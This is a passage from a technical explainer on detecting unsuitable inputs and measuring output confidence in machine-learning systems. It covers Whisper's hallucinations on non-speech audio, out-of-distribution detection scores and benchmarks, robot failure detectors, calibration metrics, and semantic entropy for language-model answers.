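Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, often has no effective check for the simplest unsuitable input, audio in which nobody is speaking. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues ran it on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. According to Zolkepli's summary in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority.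 They were more common for speakers with long pauses, a symptom of aphasia.

Even a 1% chance of invented text per clip adds up over a long conversation. If software splits a medical consultation into 60 clips, each with an independent 1% chance, the transcript has a 45% chance of containing at least one invention. This is a silent failure, because a doctor who reads the transcript later sees a fluent sentence that nothing marks as invented.

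One part of Whisper encodes the sound, and another writes text one piece at a time, using both the sound and the words so far. When the sound carries little information, the model relies mainly on patterns in written language, so phrases such as "thank you for watching" come up repeatedly.

Later tests show that the problem persists, though the rates vary widely. Zolkepli ran Whisper large-v3 on 42 clips of room noise, and it produced words for 61.9% of them. It did the same for 97.0% of 600 music clips. Both figures rise to 100% if a lone full stop counts as output. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, tested the same model on other non-speech sounds, and it produced text for 40.3% of them, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Anyone comparing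 two products on this measure therefore needs to use the same recordings and definition of output for both.

Some newer models do better, but not all are reliable. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested several on a set of noise recordings without speech. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the files, and FunASR for 29.3%. The paper's own model, trained to recognise uncertain signals, did so for 4.5%. *MECAT* (2025) gave general audio models two clips without speech, which is too few to rank the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro correctly reported no speech, while one version of Qwen2.5-Omni reported someone saying "I'm going to go ahead and do that."

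#### Detecting silence without deleting speech

The obvious input check is a voice activity detector, a small program that passes only the speech it detects to the model. If it is too strict, it removes speech from quiet or hesitant speakers. *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024) reports that some of the largest transcription errors came from real speech that the software had dropped as "no speech". In the same study, Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 38.4% for people with aphasia, against 25.0% for the comparison group. The people whose transcripts are most likely to contain invented sentences may therefore also be the most likely to have their real speech left out.

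Training a model to output nothing when there is no speech can have the same effect. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had added non-speech audio to its training. The model produced words for only 16.7% of the room-noise clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. It also returned nothing for 58% of the clips of repeated speech.

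Other repairs work on the transcript. Barański and colleagues compiled a list of common invented phrases and deleted them from transcripts, which reduced errors overall. Such a list can't distinguish an invented "thank you for watching" from a real one at the end of a video. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) uses timing instead. On the AphasiaBank recordings that had caused trouble for Whisper, this model produced no harmful inventions but got stuck repeating text on 10 of them. Its developers removed the repeats by deleting any piece of text that supposedly took less than 50 milliseconds to say.

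Developers can also change the model itself. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) adjusted Whisper's internal signals as it ran. For large-v3, this cut the share of non-speech clips with invented text from 86.88% to 27.33%. Transcription of real speech became slightly worse.

Zolkepli instead trained Whisper on both silence and synthetic recordings of the phrases it commonly invents, to give it examples of when to write them and when not to. The best version wrote words on 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. This is the most promising of these results because both kinds of error fell. But this version still wrote words on 47.8% of a harder set of real recordings without a voice, so a hospital using it would want a separate check for speech.

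### Typos and tone in medical messages

A typed message can pass every check in this sequence and still mislead a model. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in ways that should not affect medical advice, such as adding typos or extra spaces, or making the tone more uncertain or dramatic. They left the symptoms unchanged, then asked four language models, including GPT-4, what care the patient needed. After the changes, the models recommended managing the problem at home about 7 to 9% more often. The models are now old, so the size of the effect may not apply to current ones, but the direction is worrying because someone who is frightened, in a hurry or writing in a second language would be more likely to be told they didn't need a doctor.

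Rejecting such messages would make matters worse by turning away the same people. Some repairs are safe, such as removing extra spaces. Correcting spelling is riskier in medicine. Hydralazine lowers blood pressure and hydroxyzine treats itching, and a spellchecker could turn a misspelling of one into the other. Tone is even harder to correct safely, because "I'm not sure, but I think my chest feels tight" may reflect a patient's manner or real uncertainty about the symptom.

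The method for missing values can also help here. The system can run the model on both the original message and a tidied copy, then compare the advice. If one version leads to "see a doctor today" and the other to "rest at home", a nurse should read the original before anyone replies.

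## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

The hospital's content check could recognise the knee film because its developers had trained it on X-rays of the whole body. They can't collect examples of everything that might arrive, such as a vet's X-ray of a dog or images from a machine not yet built. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that differs from the training data in a way that may make the model's output unreliable. An OOD detector is meant to catch such inputs without needing examples of them, by measuring how much each input differs from the training data.

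*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark covering about 40 detection methods, describes the usual design. A function *S* gives each input a score, and the detector flags the input if the score is at or above a threshold λ. Developers often set λ using only data like the training data. For example, they might score 10,000 ordinary chest X-rays and set λ to the value that 5% of them exceed. A better choice also takes into account the harm each kind of error would do.

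### Five ways to score an input

The simplest score uses the classifier's own confidence. Suppose a model sorts films into chest, limb and skull, and produces a raw output *f* for each. The softmax function turns these into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*f*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*f*ⱼ)

The maximum softmax probability is the largest *p*ᵢ, and the detector flags the film if this probability is low. This works only if a picture resembling none of the three classes leaves the probability spread among them, but the theorem about distant inputs showed that this often doesn't happen.

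The energy score uses the same raw outputs but keeps information that softmax discards:

*E* = −log Σⱼ e^(*f*ⱼ)

A higher energy suggests a less familiar input. Suppose one film has outputs (12, 4, 3) and another has (4, −4, −5), which are the same numbers with 8 subtracted from each. Softmax depends only on the differences between outputs, so both films get a probability of 99.95% for chest. Their energies are about −12 and −4, because the response for chest was strong for the first film but weak for the second, where it was only higher than two even weaker responses.

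*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real pair like this. A classifier trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle gave a familiar picture a softmax confidence of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones, using energy instead of softmax cut the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 51% to 33%. On two of the six sets, however, energy ranked the images slightly worse than softmax did. The standard training loss depends only on differences between outputs, so it doesn't guarantee that familiar inputs will have low energy.

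Other methods look inside the model. Before its final step, a classifier has turned the picture into a list of perhaps 2,000 numbers, called features, which we can treat as a point *z* in space. Training images of the same class form a cluster. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far *z* is from the nearest cluster, relative to how much the features normally vary:

*D*² = min over classes *c* of (*z* − μ_*c*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ_*c*)

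Here μ_*c* is the centre of class *c*, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 among chest films and another has one of 10. A film 5 units from the centre on the first feature has a *D*² of 25, which is very unusual, while a film 5 units away on the second has a *D*² of 0.25, which is ordinary.

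This treats each cluster as an ellipse, and real clusters can have other shapes. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids the assumption by measuring how far *z* is from actual training images:

*S* = ‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎‖

where *z*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th closest training image. Developers usually choose a *k* well above 1. If a single knee film had slipped into the chest training set, then with *k* = 1 every similar knee would look familiar. The disadvantage is that the detector has to store and search the features of the training images, which Zhang and colleagues found can make it far slower than methods that use only the outputs.

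Finally, developers can train several models on the same data from different random starting points. The models will mostly agree on inputs like the training data, but nothing forces them to agree elsewhere. One measure of disagreement is

*H*(average of the models' probabilities) − average of each model's *H*

where *H* is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. If two models both give 50% to "chest" and 50% to "limb", the disagreement is 0, because they agree that the film is ambiguous. If one gives 99% to "chest" and the other 99% to "limb", the average is again 50–50, but the disagreement is 0.92 bits out of a possible 1. Five models also cost about five times as much to run as one.

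### What the accuracy figures mean

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. Suppose two unfamiliar inputs score 9 and 6, and three familiar ones score 7, 3 and 1. The unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

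AUROC describes the ranking over all thresholds, but a hospital has to choose a single threshold. Zhang and colleagues define the false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR@95, as the share of familiar inputs that a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. Many other researchers, including Liu and colleagues, use the same name for the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. The two numbers can be very different for the same detector.

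#### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common OOD inputs are, which neither measure reflects. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is OOD, and a detector catches 95% of them with a 5% false-alarm rate. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are OOD and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar inputs, so only 95 of its 5,090 flags, or about 2%, are correct.

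At 240 films a day, the hospital would get about 12 false alarms daily and one real alarm every four or five days. Staff who have dismissed fifty false alarms in a row are likely to dismiss the next flag too. For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

If the file and content checks described earlier have already removed most of the unsuitable films, unfamiliar films are even rarer among those that reach the detector, and a smaller share of its flags are correct. Running those checks first is still better than leaving the obvious cases to the detector, but developers should estimate its false alarms using the films that reach it, with familiar and unfamiliar films in their real proportions.

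### Why detection is hard

A holiday photograph is far novelty for the chest model, since it differs from the training data in almost every way. A chest film of a ten-year-old is near novelty. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the best method that needed no retraining had an AUROC of 95.7% on far novelty and 78.2% on near novelty. The gap comes partly from how they formed the groups, because for ImageNet they counted the sets that were difficult for detectors as near. On a smaller benchmark, where they grouped images by content, the best AUROCs for such methods were 93.5% on far novelty and 90.6% on near novelty.

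New classes that resemble the training classes are hard to detect, partly because classifiers learn only the features that help them separate the classes they were trained on. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. Learning what distinguishes a dog from a cat would not have improved the network's training results, and its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, so no method could reliably tell the two apart from those features alone. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

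#### Why likelihood can mislead

Using a generative model to detect unfamiliar images seems more direct, but it can fail. Such a model learns the distribution of the training images without class labels, and many can calculate a likelihood for any new image. A detector could then flag images with low likelihood. However, Nalisnick and colleagues found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers, which were not in their training data, than to photographs of animals and vehicles.

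Part of the explanation is that the most likely single outcome can be very atypical. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 1,000 times. The most likely exact sequence is 1,000 heads, which is about 10⁷⁰ times as likely as any particular sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails. Yet nobody would ever see 1,000 heads, because only one sequence has 1,000 heads and an enormous number have roughly 600. Smooth, simple images can similarly get a high likelihood from a model whose training images were nearly all more complicated.

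Li and colleagues add a more general objection, which follows from Bayes' theorem:

odds that *x* is unfamiliar = [*p*(*x* | unfamiliar) / *p*(*x* | familiar)] × prior odds

A generative model of the training data estimates only *p*(*x* | familiar). To detect unfamiliar inputs, developers would also need to know how those inputs are distributed, and usually they don't. Improving the generative model may therefore not improve detection. In one experiment, a simple model of ImageNet features detected unfamiliar images better after researchers deliberately made it fit the familiar data less well.

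#### No detector for every kind of novelty

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang and colleagues proved that under broad conditions no algorithm trained only on familiar data can reliably learn a good detector for every kind of unfamiliar input.

Intuitively, a finite training set leaves gaps, and a new film may fall into one. The film may show a supported patient of a type that the training set happened to miss, such as someone with the heart on the right, or it may come from a machine the system does not support. If the training data are the same in both cases, the detector is too, so it makes the same decision about the film and is wrong in one case.

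The paper also proves that learning is possible under narrower conditions, so the result does not make detectors useless, but it does mean that every detector relies on assumptions about which differences matter. Developers have to test those assumptions on the kinds of unfamiliar input they expect.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Li and colleagues argue that the standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs confuse unfamiliarity with error. A model can mislabel a familiar kind of X-ray when a faint shadow could be either a tumour or an old scar, and it can correctly label an X-ray from a new machine. Softmax and energy scores measure how strongly the model favours one of its known labels, and distance scores measure whether the input's features are unusual. None of these scores is the probability that the input came from a different source than the training data.

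In their experiments, uncertainty scores were too high for some familiar images and too low for some unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet pictures contain several objects, so more than one label is correct. Models were much less certain about these pictures than about other familiar ones, and uncertainty scores separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 60%. On a set of striped textures that belonged to no known category, the models were as confident as on familiar images, and the scores did no better than chance.

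Another weakness of relying on disagreement among models is that the disagreement shrinks as the training set grows, even on unfamiliar inputs, because the models that fit the data become more alike. When Li and colleagues added familiar training data in one experiment, a method based on this kind of uncertainty got worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

The obvious remedy is to train the model on examples that belong to none of its categories. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of neither. The network then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but was poor at rejecting hamsters and mice. A related method trains the model to be uncertain about a large collection of outside images. In Li and colleagues' tests, this improved detection of most new categories but reduced accuracy on familiar categories in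 altered form by more than 10%.

That loss matters because a system should often handle an unusual input, such as a blurred photograph of a dog, instead of rejecting it. When Zhang and colleagues counted blurred and restyled pictures of known categories as familiar, the AUROC for maximum softmax probability on near novelty fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. In a hospital, such a detector could flag slightly noisy films that the model would have read correctly.

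Safety engineers still have a good reason to look for unfamiliar inputs, because the evidence that a system is safe applies only to its stated operating conditions. Even if the chest model scores a film from an untested machine correctly, the hospital has no grounds to rely on its score for the next one. Hodge and colleagues include anomalous inputs, model uncertainty and unsafe outputs under OOD detection.

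The two positions are compatible. Li and colleagues show that one number from a classifier cannot identify both unfamiliar inputs and doubtful outputs, and a safety engineer can accept this by using a separate signal for each. Staff should check the machine after a run of unfamiliar films, but ask a radiologist about a doubtful reading of an ordinary film.

### Results on image benchmarks

Detectors have improved a lot since 2023 on the image sets that OpenOOD uses with ImageNet. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detection methods on EVA02-L, a large image model. The table gives the best method's result for each set, using a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. The "near" and "far" groups are OpenOOD's.

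| Unfamiliar images | Group | Wrongly accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | Far | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| OpenImage-O (varied objects) | Far | 5.8% | 98.8% |
| NINCO (hand-checked objects) | Near | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| Textures | Far | 21.2% | 94.1% |
| SSB-hard (similar categories) | Near | 33.1% | 92.7% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Not in OpenOOD | 65.0% | 84.2% |

These figures somewhat overstate how well detectors would work in practice, because the researchers picked the best of 21 methods separately for each set, and a hospital can't do that for inputs it has not seen. EVA02-L had also probably seen many of the "unfamiliar" categories in SSB-hard, which come from a larger version of ImageNet that it trained on before its final training on the 1,000 categories. As models train on more of the internet, it becomes harder to find images that are new to them. Some of the older sets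 can instead make detectors look worse than they are, because they contain pictures of known categories, which a detector is right to accept.

Textures is also in the far group but was harder for this model than NINCO, which is in the near group. Difficulty depends on the model and the detector as well as the images, so a good result on the far group is weak evidence of how well a detector will do on any particular input.

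The last row is a new set of mislabelled ImageNet images. The original annotators had put each one in one of the 1,000 categories, but later reviewers found that they belonged in none. One image, labelled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish. Rozumnyi and colleagues checked 2,597 doubtful images and kept 655 whose real identity they could establish. These images had already fooled people, so the set is closer to a worst case than to normal use, but it resembles the near novelty that matters in medicine, such as a rare disease that looks like a common one. The best of the eight ordinary classifiers the researchers tested still accepted 64.4% of the images.

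No scoring method was best in every test. In the 2023 tests on ImageNet, the basic Mahalanobis distance reached only 55.4% AUROC on near novelty. In 2026, newer versions that first scale every feature list to the same length worked best for six of the eight classifiers on the new set. Methods also need adjusting for each kind of data. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, a 2026 paper, notes that developers tuned most detectors on everyday photographs, and it re-tunes them for each benchmark. A hospital would likewise have to re-tune its detector on its own films.

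#### Using names for what might arrive

Vision-language models, trained on images paired with text, allow a different method. They can measure how well a picture matches any written name, so developers can give them names for unwanted categories as well as supported ones. The detector calculates

similarity to supported names / similarity to all names

and flags the picture if this share is low. The similarities are exponentials, as in softmax, so the best match dominates.

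The results depend heavily on the choice of unwanted names. Rozumnyi and colleagues first took names from a general dictionary, keeping those least like the 1,000 known categories. With these names, the detectors accepted an average of 74.6% of the new set across eight vision-language models. The researchers then asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each known category, and the average fell to 58.6%. When they supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, the average fell to 13.8%, and the best model accepted 6.0%.

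The models could therefore distinguish most of these objects, but only when given information about what to look for. This fits Li and colleagues' argument that a detector needs information about the unfamiliar inputs as well as the familiar ones. For the hospital, this suggests listing many plausible wrong inputs, such as X-rays of abdomens, animals and children's chests, and using a general detector for the rest.

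These models do not perform better on every dataset. The vision-language detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) had an AUROC of 96.7% on Textures, above EVA02-L's best result, but 84.2% on NINCO, well below EVA02-L's best.

### Detecting failures in robots

Robots are an example of why unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs need separate treatment. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cube in the bowl", and produces a robot's movements. Its developers want it to handle new tasks, which it couldn't do if a detector stopped the robot whenever something was new. But these models also fail more often on new tasks. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) gives typical success rates of 80–90% on tasks from training and 30–60% on new ones.

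Their method, also called SAFE, learns to recognise failure instead of novelty. The researchers run the robot many times and label each run as a success or a failure. They then train a small network on the large model's internal features to estimate, at each moment, whether the current run will fail. An alarm sounds if the estimate crosses a threshold that changes during the run.

SAFE sets the threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the scores of past successful runs to find a limit that most of them stayed below. If the user chooses α = 0.1, at most about 10% of successful runs should set off a false alarm. This guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

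In simulation, averaged over four combinations of model and test, Mahalanobis distance predicted failure almost as well as one version of SAFE on tasks used to train the detector, with an AUROC of 80.3% against 81.4%. On new tasks, the AUROC fell to 67.5% for Mahalanobis distance and 78.0% for that version of SAFE. A distance score can detect failures when unusual behaviour generally means failure, but it is less useful when successful runs can look unusual too.

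#### SAFECAST

SAFE's weakness is that its threshold depends on familiar conditions. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by rerunning the robot with distracting objects added to the scene or the instruction reworded. They used the new runs both to train the failure detector and to set its threshold. They then tested SAFE and SAFECAST under other changes, which for the real robot arm included new objects and tasks, clutter, and different lighting and starting positions.

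The table shows F1, which combines the share of alarms that were real with the share of failures that set off an alarm. A perfect detector scores 1. Each figure is an average over values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and over 30 repetitions. The models OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST controlled the robots.

| Test | Alarm on every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
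| Real robot, π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Real robot, π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in every test, but the first column shows that on the real robot with π0, a detector that sounded the alarm on every run would have had a higher F1 than either method. F1 gives no credit for leaving successful runs alone, and an F1 of 0.73 for constant alarms implies that about 58% of the runs failed. In the reverse of the base-rate problem with rare inputs, when failures are common, most alarms are right even if the detector can't tell failures from successes. A constant alarm would be useless in practice because the robot would never finish a task, but the result shows that SAFECAST was missing many failures. At α = 0.1, which allows few false alarms, its F1 with π0 was 0.30, against 0.17 for SAFE.

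Rajaprakash and colleagues also report an AUROC for each method, but they calculate it only over the thresholds they tried, so 0.5 does not represent chance and the figures are not comparable with those for SAFE above. SAFECAST scored higher than SAFE on this measure in all four tests, but the gain for OpenVLA was not statistically significant after they corrected for 12 comparisons.

For π0 on the real arm, the researchers had only 23 successful runs for setting the threshold, including the altered ones. Simulation may help with this shortage of real data. A detector trained in simulation, with a threshold set on real altered runs, had an F1 of 0.52 on the real robot, compared with 0.48 for one that used only real runs.

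The detector generally did worse when the researchers combined the original two kinds of alteration, distracting objects and reworded instructions, with changes to lighting, table texture and other conditions. They also note that SAFECAST may fail under changes unlike those in its training, and that it does not restore the guarantee on false alarms when conditions change. A factory would need to count missed failures and false alarms on its own tasks before relying on the detector to stop a robot arm.

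## Measuring confidence in an output

A film of a familiar kind can still get a wrong reading, and a detector for unfamiliar inputs has no reason to flag it. The hospital therefore also needs to know how likely each reading is to be correct. Nobody can test a confidence of 90% on a single film, because the reading is simply right or wrong. Over many films, though, about 90% of the readings with that confidence should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this condition as

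*P*(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1.

### Expected calibration error

No test set is large enough to check every value of *p*. Developers instead sort outputs into bins of similar confidence, such as 90–100%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of outputs that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs *n*_b in each bin *b*:

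ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b / *n*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose the hospital compares 1,000 of the system's readings with later CT scans. The system assigned 95% confidence to 600 of them, and 85% of those were right. It assigned 70% confidence to the other 400, and 65% of those were right.

ECE = 0.6 × |0.85 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.70| = 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08

The system was overconfident in both bins, by 8 percentage points on average. ECE doesn't record the direction of a gap, so developers have to check that separately. The result also depends on how they draw the bins, and small bins produce gaps by chance. If a bin holds 25 outputs with 80% confidence and the true accuracy is also 80%, the measured accuracy will still typically be about 6 points off.

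A system can have a low ECE and still be badly calibrated for a subgroup. Suppose it has 80% confidence in each of 1,000 readings, 800 of films from the X-ray department and 200 of bedside films. It gets 680 of the department films right (85%) and 120 of the bedside films (60%). That makes 800 out of 1,000, so the ECE is zero, but the bedside readings, which are of the sickest patients, are wrong twice as often as the confidence implies. Developers need to calculate the ECE separately for each group that matters, with enough films in each.

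### Calibration and ranking

A well-calibrated system may still be unable to rank right outputs above wrong ones. AUROC can measure this ranking too, with right and wrong outputs in place of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A system that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in everything is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 50%, and its confidence can't help staff choose which readings to check. An equally accurate system that reports 99% for every right output and 98% for every wrong one has an AUROC of 100%, but its ECE is about 0.19.

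Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. If a system's answers are wrong whenever it reports 98% confidence, developers could learn this from labelled examples and correct the score. But no adjustment to the scores can produce a ranking if the system reports the same confidence for every output.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average of (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect score is 0, and reporting 50% every time gives 0.25. The system that always reports 80% scores 0.16, while the one that ranks perfectly scores 0.19 because 98% confidence in a wrong output gives a squared error of about 0.96.

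### Ambiguous data and lack of knowledge

Some uncertainty comes from the data, and statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a faint shadow of a certain kind might be a tumour in 40% of patients and an old scar in the rest. If the two look identical on an X-ray, the best a model can do is report a 40% chance of a tumour. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as when the training set contained so few of these shadows that the 40% figure is itself a rough estimate.

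More training data of the same kind reduces only epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge. Suppose 10 of 25 X-ray films showing a certain kind of shadow came from patients with a tumour. The resulting estimate of 40% has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 25), or about 10 percentage points. If the estimate is still 40% with 2,500 films, the standard error is about 1 point, but the next patient with such a shadow still has a 40% chance of a tumour. To find out more about that patient, the doctor needs a different input, such as a CT scan.

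A single confidence figure doesn't show which kind of uncertainty it reflects. Disagreement among several models, described in the section on unfamiliar inputs, can help because it estimates the epistemic part, as *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) explains. The estimate can be too low, since models can agree about something none of them has learned.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of their time were more accurate than older ones but also more overconfident. The overconfidence arises partly because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can reduce its training loss further only by raising its confidence.

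Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence with a single number, the temperature *T*. Developers divide each raw output *f* by *T* before applying the softmax function:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*f*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*f*ⱼ/*T*)

Suppose a system's raw outputs for a film are 4 for chest, 2 for limb and 0 for skull. With *T* = 1, the probability of chest is 87%. With *T* = 2, the outputs become 2, 1 and 0, and the probability falls to 67%. Chest is still the most probable, so the system's accuracy does not change.

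To choose *T*, developers freeze the model and run it on labelled examples it did not train on. For each candidate *T*, they add up −log(*p*) over the examples, where *p* is the probability of the correct class, and keep the value with the lowest total. A confident mistake adds a lot to the total, so an overconfident model ends up with a *T* above 1.

Guo and colleagues used this method to cut the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013 for one network that sorted photographs into 100 categories. But the same *T* applies to every input, so it could not fix the problem with bedside films, which requires lowering confidence in those readings while raising it in the department's.

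### Ensembles

An ensemble measures confidence by averaging the probabilities from several models. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced the method known as deep ensembles. Developers can run perhaps five models on each input, using the same ones that measure disagreement. If the five models put the probability of a collapsed lung at 99%, 97%, 95%, 60% and 30%, the average is 76%, whereas a hospital with only one of these models might have seen 99%.

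Averaging can also make the system underconfident. Suppose each model reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, but the models make different mistakes. Together they might be right 88% of the time, while their average confidence stays at 80%. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) describes two ways to add temperature scaling. Developers can fit a temperature to each model separately, or fit one to the whole ensemble, which accounts for the effect of averaging.

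### Calibration under distribution shift

A temperature chosen on ordinary films may be wrong for other films. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by damaging test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The table shows the median ECE and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the cases exceeded.

| Method | Small photographs, median | Small photographs, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
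|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still helped on these images, but much less when they were heavily damaged. On altered advertising data, it gave a worse Brier score than no correction. Ensembles did best in most of the tests, and an ensemble of five models gave most of the benefit of a larger one.

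Those networks are now old, and the damage was artificial. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) used eight tasks with real shifts, including mammograms from different scanners and chest X-rays from different sources. Ensembles again improved calibration, and those whose members started from large pretrained models did best. Fitting a temperature to each model before averaging worked better on shifted images, while fitting one after averaging generally worked better on familiar images. For single models, adding a few unrelated pictures of textures to the examples used for choosing *T* improved calibration on shifted images but often worsened it on familiar ones.

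*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) reported less encouraging results for satellite images. It tested 16 image encoders, which turn pictures into features, under simulated cloud and other damage. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles made up for the loss of calibration. Ensembles did worse here than in the earlier studies, possibly because the researchers kept each encoder fixed, so every member of an ensemble received the same damaged features. A method based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

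Training on satellite images did not keep the encoders well calibrated under cloud either. On two of the datasets, satellite encoders and encoders trained on everyday photographs both had an ECE of about 0.02 on clear images. At the third level of cloud, ECE rose to 0.44 for the satellite encoders and 0.25 for the others. At the highest level, average accuracy across the encoders fell to 15%, but confidence stayed so high that a rule to withhold low-confidence answers would have withheld almost none. A confidence threshold is therefore a poor substitute for checking image quality.

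### Confidence in a language model's answer

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each. Averaging these probabilities over the answer gives a confidence score with almost no extra computation, but the score reflects wording as well as content. A model that divides its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" gets a lower confidence score even though both mean the same thing. When a model reasons before it answers, the score can be too high. The reasoning usually determines the answer before the model writes it out, so the answer's tokens get high probabilities even when the reasoning was wrong.

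Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which they can do even if the provider hides the token probabilities. But according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

Agreement among repeated answers is another measure of confidence. If a model answers the same question ten times and gives the same answer seven times, its confidence in that answer is 70%. This takes about ten times as much computation, and the software has to recognise when differently worded answers mean the same thing.

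#### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with wording by grouping answers according to meaning. Software puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. It then calculates the entropy over the groups:

*H* = −Σ_c *p*(*c*) log₂ *p*(*c*)

where *p*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*. (When token probabilities are available, the software can use them to estimate the shares more precisely.) If ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one, the entropy is 1.16 bits. If all ten mean the same thing, it is 0, even if no two use the same words. Counting each wording as a different answer would have given 3.32 bits.

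The method targets answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 79.0%, compared with 69.1% for entropy over exact wordings and 69.8% for asking the model whether its own answer was true and using the probability it gave to "True". The tests used older models, such as Llama 2, and the last method improved with model size, so the gap may be smaller now.

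Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If the training data contained a common misconception, all ten answers may repeat it, giving an entropy of 0. The software can also group answers incorrectly. In one case, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, which made a correct reply look doubtful. Developers also need labelled examples to convert entropy into a probability of error.

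#### Probes

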